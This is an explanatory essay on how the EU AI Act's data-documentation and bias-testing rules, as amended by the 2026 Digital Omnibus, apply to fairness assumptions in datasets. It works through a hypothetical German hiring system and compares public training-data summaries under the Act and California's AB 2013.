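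It would be better to use the model to interview the creator. The model could fill in the counts, quote the paper where it has an answer, and leave the reasons blank. It could then prompt the creator to explain why there are four racial groups and not seven, or what annotators did with a face that fitted none of them. This would save the creator most of the typing but still require them to think about the reasons. None of these researchers tested such an interview, and creators might still give careless answers, but even "we copied the list from an older dataset" would be more informative than a well-written guess.

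## The EU AI Act: documentation of data as a legal duty

Companies rarely face consequences for leaving a question blank on a dataset card. But the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk to document their data, and regulators can fine those that don't. A provider is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

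These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for hiring and credit systems on August 2, 2026, but in July an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028.

### What the data are supposed to measure

Article 10 contains the main rules on data. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text with the July changes marked. Providers must manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose, and their practices must cover eight listed subjects. One is the formulation of assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

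Article 10's duty to state what the data are assumed to represent is very close to Jacobs and Wallach's distinction between a construct and its operationalization. If a hiring model learns from supervisors' ratings, the provider has to state its assumption that a rating represents how well someone works. None of the 57 questions in the original datasheet is so direct. But Article 10 doesn't require anyone to show that the assumption is true. An inspector who thinks ratings are a poor measure of work would have to argue that the provider's practices were unsuitable, or that the data weren't "relevant", which is a separate requirement.

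The provider must also examine its data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps against them. Another of the eight subjects is gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The lack of a column for ethnic origin could be such a gap if the provider needs that column to look for ethnic bias.

Datasets must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The European Commission's summary above the text leaves out the qualification and calls for datasets "free of errors", though the Commission adds that its summaries aren't binding. The qualification would matter to a provider that had used the sex column in German Credit. Before 2019 the provider could have argued that it had no reason to doubt the code table, but that argument would be much weaker now.

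All these duties fall on the provider of the system, not on the dataset's creators. A company that trains a high-risk system on data from the internet has to document the data's origin and its own assumptions, even if the creators never explained their categories and no longer answer questions.

### Datasheets without a list of questions

Providers have to put this information into technical documentation before they sell the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which the omnibus did not change. They include, where relevant, "datasheets" that describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the data was obtained, selected, labeled and cleaned.

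The annex doesn't define a datasheet or include any questions, so a provider could use the original form, Healthsheet or one of its own. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the Act's technical documentation and cites the original datasheet proposal among the work it builds on. The annex covers sensitive attributes in less detail than that proposal, mentioning neither subpopulations nor whether people reported their own attributes. Its term "main characteristics" could include the share of women in the data, but a provider might not read it that way.

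Other parts of Annex IV do more for a fairness test. The provider has to document:

- its main design choices, with "the rationale and assumptions made", including those about the groups of people on whom the system will be used
- what the system is designed to optimize, and any trade-offs
- how it tested for potentially discriminatory impacts, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
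- how accurate the system is for specific groups
- why its performance metrics are appropriate

The first item comes closest to covering a question missing from datasheets, why the creators chose their categories, but it doesn't fully cover it. A provider could write that it assumes the system will rank adult applicants in Germany and consider the question of groups settled, without explaining why its bias test used two ethnic categories rather than six.

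The dated signatures fit what Hutchinson and colleagues wanted, which was records made during a project with named owners. However, the annex requires signatures only for test reports, so a provider could still invent a reason for its categories just before launch.

A legal duty should at least leave fewer blanks than audits have found in voluntary documentation. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the Act's duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. But the duty will probably also make documentation less candid. Gebru and colleagues kept questions about compliance out of the datasheet, whereas the AI Act requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies. An engineer who writes "we doubt that these ratings are fair to women" creates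 evidence against their employer, and a company lawyer would probably suggest vaguer wording.

### Who may read the documentation

The technical documentation isn't public. A company that sells hiring software assesses its own system, and nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale. Among the sensitive areas the Act lists, which include hiring, credit and policing, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only in biometrics.

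After that, the national regulators that enforce the Act, called market surveillance authorities, can demand to see it. The text of Article 74 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives them full access to the documentation and also to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. This puts an inspector in a far better position than the reader of a datasheet, who often has to take the creator's word for how the data was made. (If the same company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose AI model underneath it, the inspector is normally the European Commission's AI Office.)

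Public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can also get the documentation. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. They also keep any power they have under other laws to question the company directly.

An employer that buys the system receives instructions for use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* sets out, but not the technical documentation. Job applicants receive neither. They can ask for an explanation of the decision in their own case and complain to the authority. An applicant who suspects that the software disfavors people with Turkish names therefore has to persuade the authority to investigate but cannot see the documents that might support the suspicion.

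### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) in November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It sets the new date for hiring and credit systems, and a date of August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

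The delay happened mainly because technical standards weren't ready and many countries hadn't set up their authorities. Standards matter because the Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without giving a number, and a standard could supply a method for deciding. As of July 2026, the European Union still described the standards as delayed. A provider with no official standard to follow must describe its own solutions in detail, and an inspector must judge them without an agreed benchmark.

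Some systems may never have to meet these documentation requirements. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies until then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but software that private employers use has no such deadline. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without this documentation. The new text leaves unclear whether retraining a model on fresh applications counts as a design change, and the outcome of many disputes will probably depend on this.

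Small and medium-sized companies may provide the contents of Annex IV on a simplified form, which the Commission has to write, and the omnibus extends this option to somewhat larger companies. If the form leaves out the line about assumptions, an inspector will learn much less about hiring tools from small software companies.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Her description fits the documentation duties, which are the same but start 16 months later. But for systems already on sale the delay can become permanent, and the omnibus also substantively changed who may collect data for a bias test.

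### Permission to ask about ethnic origin

The AI Act requires a provider to look for discrimination, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing the data needed to find it. The ban covers the GDPR's special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A provider can't easily avoid the ban by estimating ethnic origin from surnames, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

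The omnibus moved the AI Act's exception for bias testing from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which already applies. So in December 2026 a company may collect data on ethnic origin to test a hiring system, but the Act won't require it to examine its data for bias until December 2027. The European Union's stated aim was to let providers prepare.

The processing has to be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

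1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
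6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

The first condition requires a company to consider substitutes, such as synthetic applicants. Synthetic applicants could hide a real gap if they had the same flaw as the Korean personas.

The fourth condition protects people against leaks but makes testing harder. Read literally, it stops an employer from passing applicants' answers to the software company whose model it wants checked. It also seems to rule out leaving the answers with an independent auditor.

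Until July, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers, the organizations that use those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This change is sensible for hiring because usually only the employer deals with the applicants. But the extension expressly creates no obligation to test, so an employer that doesn't want to find a gap can choose not to test for one.

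The EU's data protection authorities accepted the extension with reservations. According to National Law Review, their joint opinion of January 20, 2026, recommended that such processing be limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final law adopts much of what they recommended. It keeps the words "strictly necessary" and applies all six conditions to those newly covered by the extension.

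Industry and civil society argued mostly about the Act as a whole. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause in its main obligations. Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the omnibus as a retreat from newly won protections. Neither position settles what to do about ethnic data. Companies that want fewer rules can still welcome permission to use such data for testing. Privacy campaigners can want someone to catch discriminatory software without trusting companies to hold lists of people's ethnic origin.

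The EU may still change the GDPR. DLA Piper reported in summer 2026 that the other half of the omnibus, which covers data and privacy, was still going through the legislative process.

### A hiring system under inspection

Suppose a software company sells a system in Germany that ranks applicants for office jobs and shortlists the highest-ranked. It trained the model on people its clients had hired, using each person's supervisor rating after a year as the outcome. To test for ethnic bias, it invited 2,000 new applicants to fill in a survey, and 1,200 did. The table shows what the company might record if it were fairly conscientious.

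| What the company documents | Sex | Ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men and women, because clients' forms had only these options | People with and without a "migration background", a category from German official statistics |
| Source | Applicants' answers on clients' forms | Applicants' answers to a voluntary survey |
| Share on the shortlist | Men 30%, women 29% | Without a migration background 30% (300 of 1,000), with one 24% (48 of 200) |
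| Why it needed the data | No explanation needed under Article 4a | Guessing from names was unreliable, and synthetic applicants might not resemble real ones |

The company would also record that it takes supervisors' ratings to represent performance, and why it chose to compare shares on the shortlist.

Migration background differs from ethnic origin because it depends on citizenship at birth. A person has a migration background if they or at least one parent was born without German citizenship. A Black German whose parents were both born German citizens therefore has no migration background, but the child of an Austrian does. The EU has no common list of ethnic categories, so a provider has to use a national list or create its own.

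The next table sets the four kinds of fairness assumption against what an inspector could do about each.

| Fairness assumption | Find it? | Check it? | Contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups count | Yes, in the test reports, though perhaps without reasons | Partly, by regrouping the survey answers before the company deletes them | Yes, for example by asking why there was no test by religion or disability |
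| How someone recorded who belongs to which group | Yes, if the description of sources is complete | Partly, also before deletion | Yes, if errors or refusals make the data unrepresentative |
| What the outcome stands for | Yes | Only with outside evidence about how supervisors rate people | Yes, but the Act sets no test of validity |
| Which gap is unacceptable | The measure, yes. The limit, perhaps | Only the arithmetic | Yes, but under discrimination law, because the Act gives no number |

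The first two rows depend on when the inspector arrives. Suppose the survey also asked where people's families came from. Of the 200 applicants with a migration background, the system shortlists 14 of the 100 with family from Turkey and 34 of the 100 with family from elsewhere in the EU. The reported gap of 6 percentage points therefore averages a 16-point disadvantage for the first group and a 4-point advantage for the second.

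An inspector with the survey answers could find this in minutes. But the fifth condition requires the company to delete the answers eventually, leaving only the two rates in the test report. With 200 people in the smaller group, a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance, so the inspector might well not pursue it. The deletion rule protects applicants from misuse of their data, but here it would also protect the company from further scrutiny. Keeping counts for every detailed group would solve most of the problem without keeping anyone's individual answers, although very small groups would still need some protection. Article 4a does not prevent companies from keeping these counts, though Annex IV does not clearly require them to.

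The supervisor ratings are harder to deal with. The inspector can read that the company treats ratings as a measure of performance, which is more than most datasheets would reveal. But the dataset contains only the ratings, so it can't show whether supervisors give people of Turkish descent lower ratings for the same work. Finding that bias would take other evidence, such as sales figures or a study in which supervisors rate identical work under different names. The company also has no ratings for applicants whom its clients turned down.

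EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, for which American lenders are no longer liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A court ultimately decides whether a gap of 6 or 16 points is too large, based on how well the company can justify its practice. If the company recorded its real reasons, the documentation can provide them to the court.

### Public summaries of training data

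Another part of the AI Act and a California law require public documentation, but for a different purpose. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission's template for the summary mainly covers data sources: public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. One aim is to help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work.

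Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary includes where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted material, when the developer collected them, and how it cleaned them.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to list protected attributes, report the size of any group or explain its categories. The EU template allows a general description in which a company could mention demographics. AB 2013 comes closest by requiring developers to say whether the data include personal information, which California's privacy law defines broadly enough to cover a person's race. The answer is bound to be yes for a model trained on much of the web, and it doesn't show who is in the data. The law also requires developers to describe the types of labels in labeled datasets,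 so a developer who used race labels might have to mention them, but not say who assigned them.

These summaries would not help the German software company much if it built its hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model. Annex IV requires it to describe any pre-trained system it used, and Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier about the information it needs. How much it learns about the people in the original training data depends on that agreement. It can compare shortlisting rates without this information, because that test needs only the finished system and applicants willing to state their ethnic origin.
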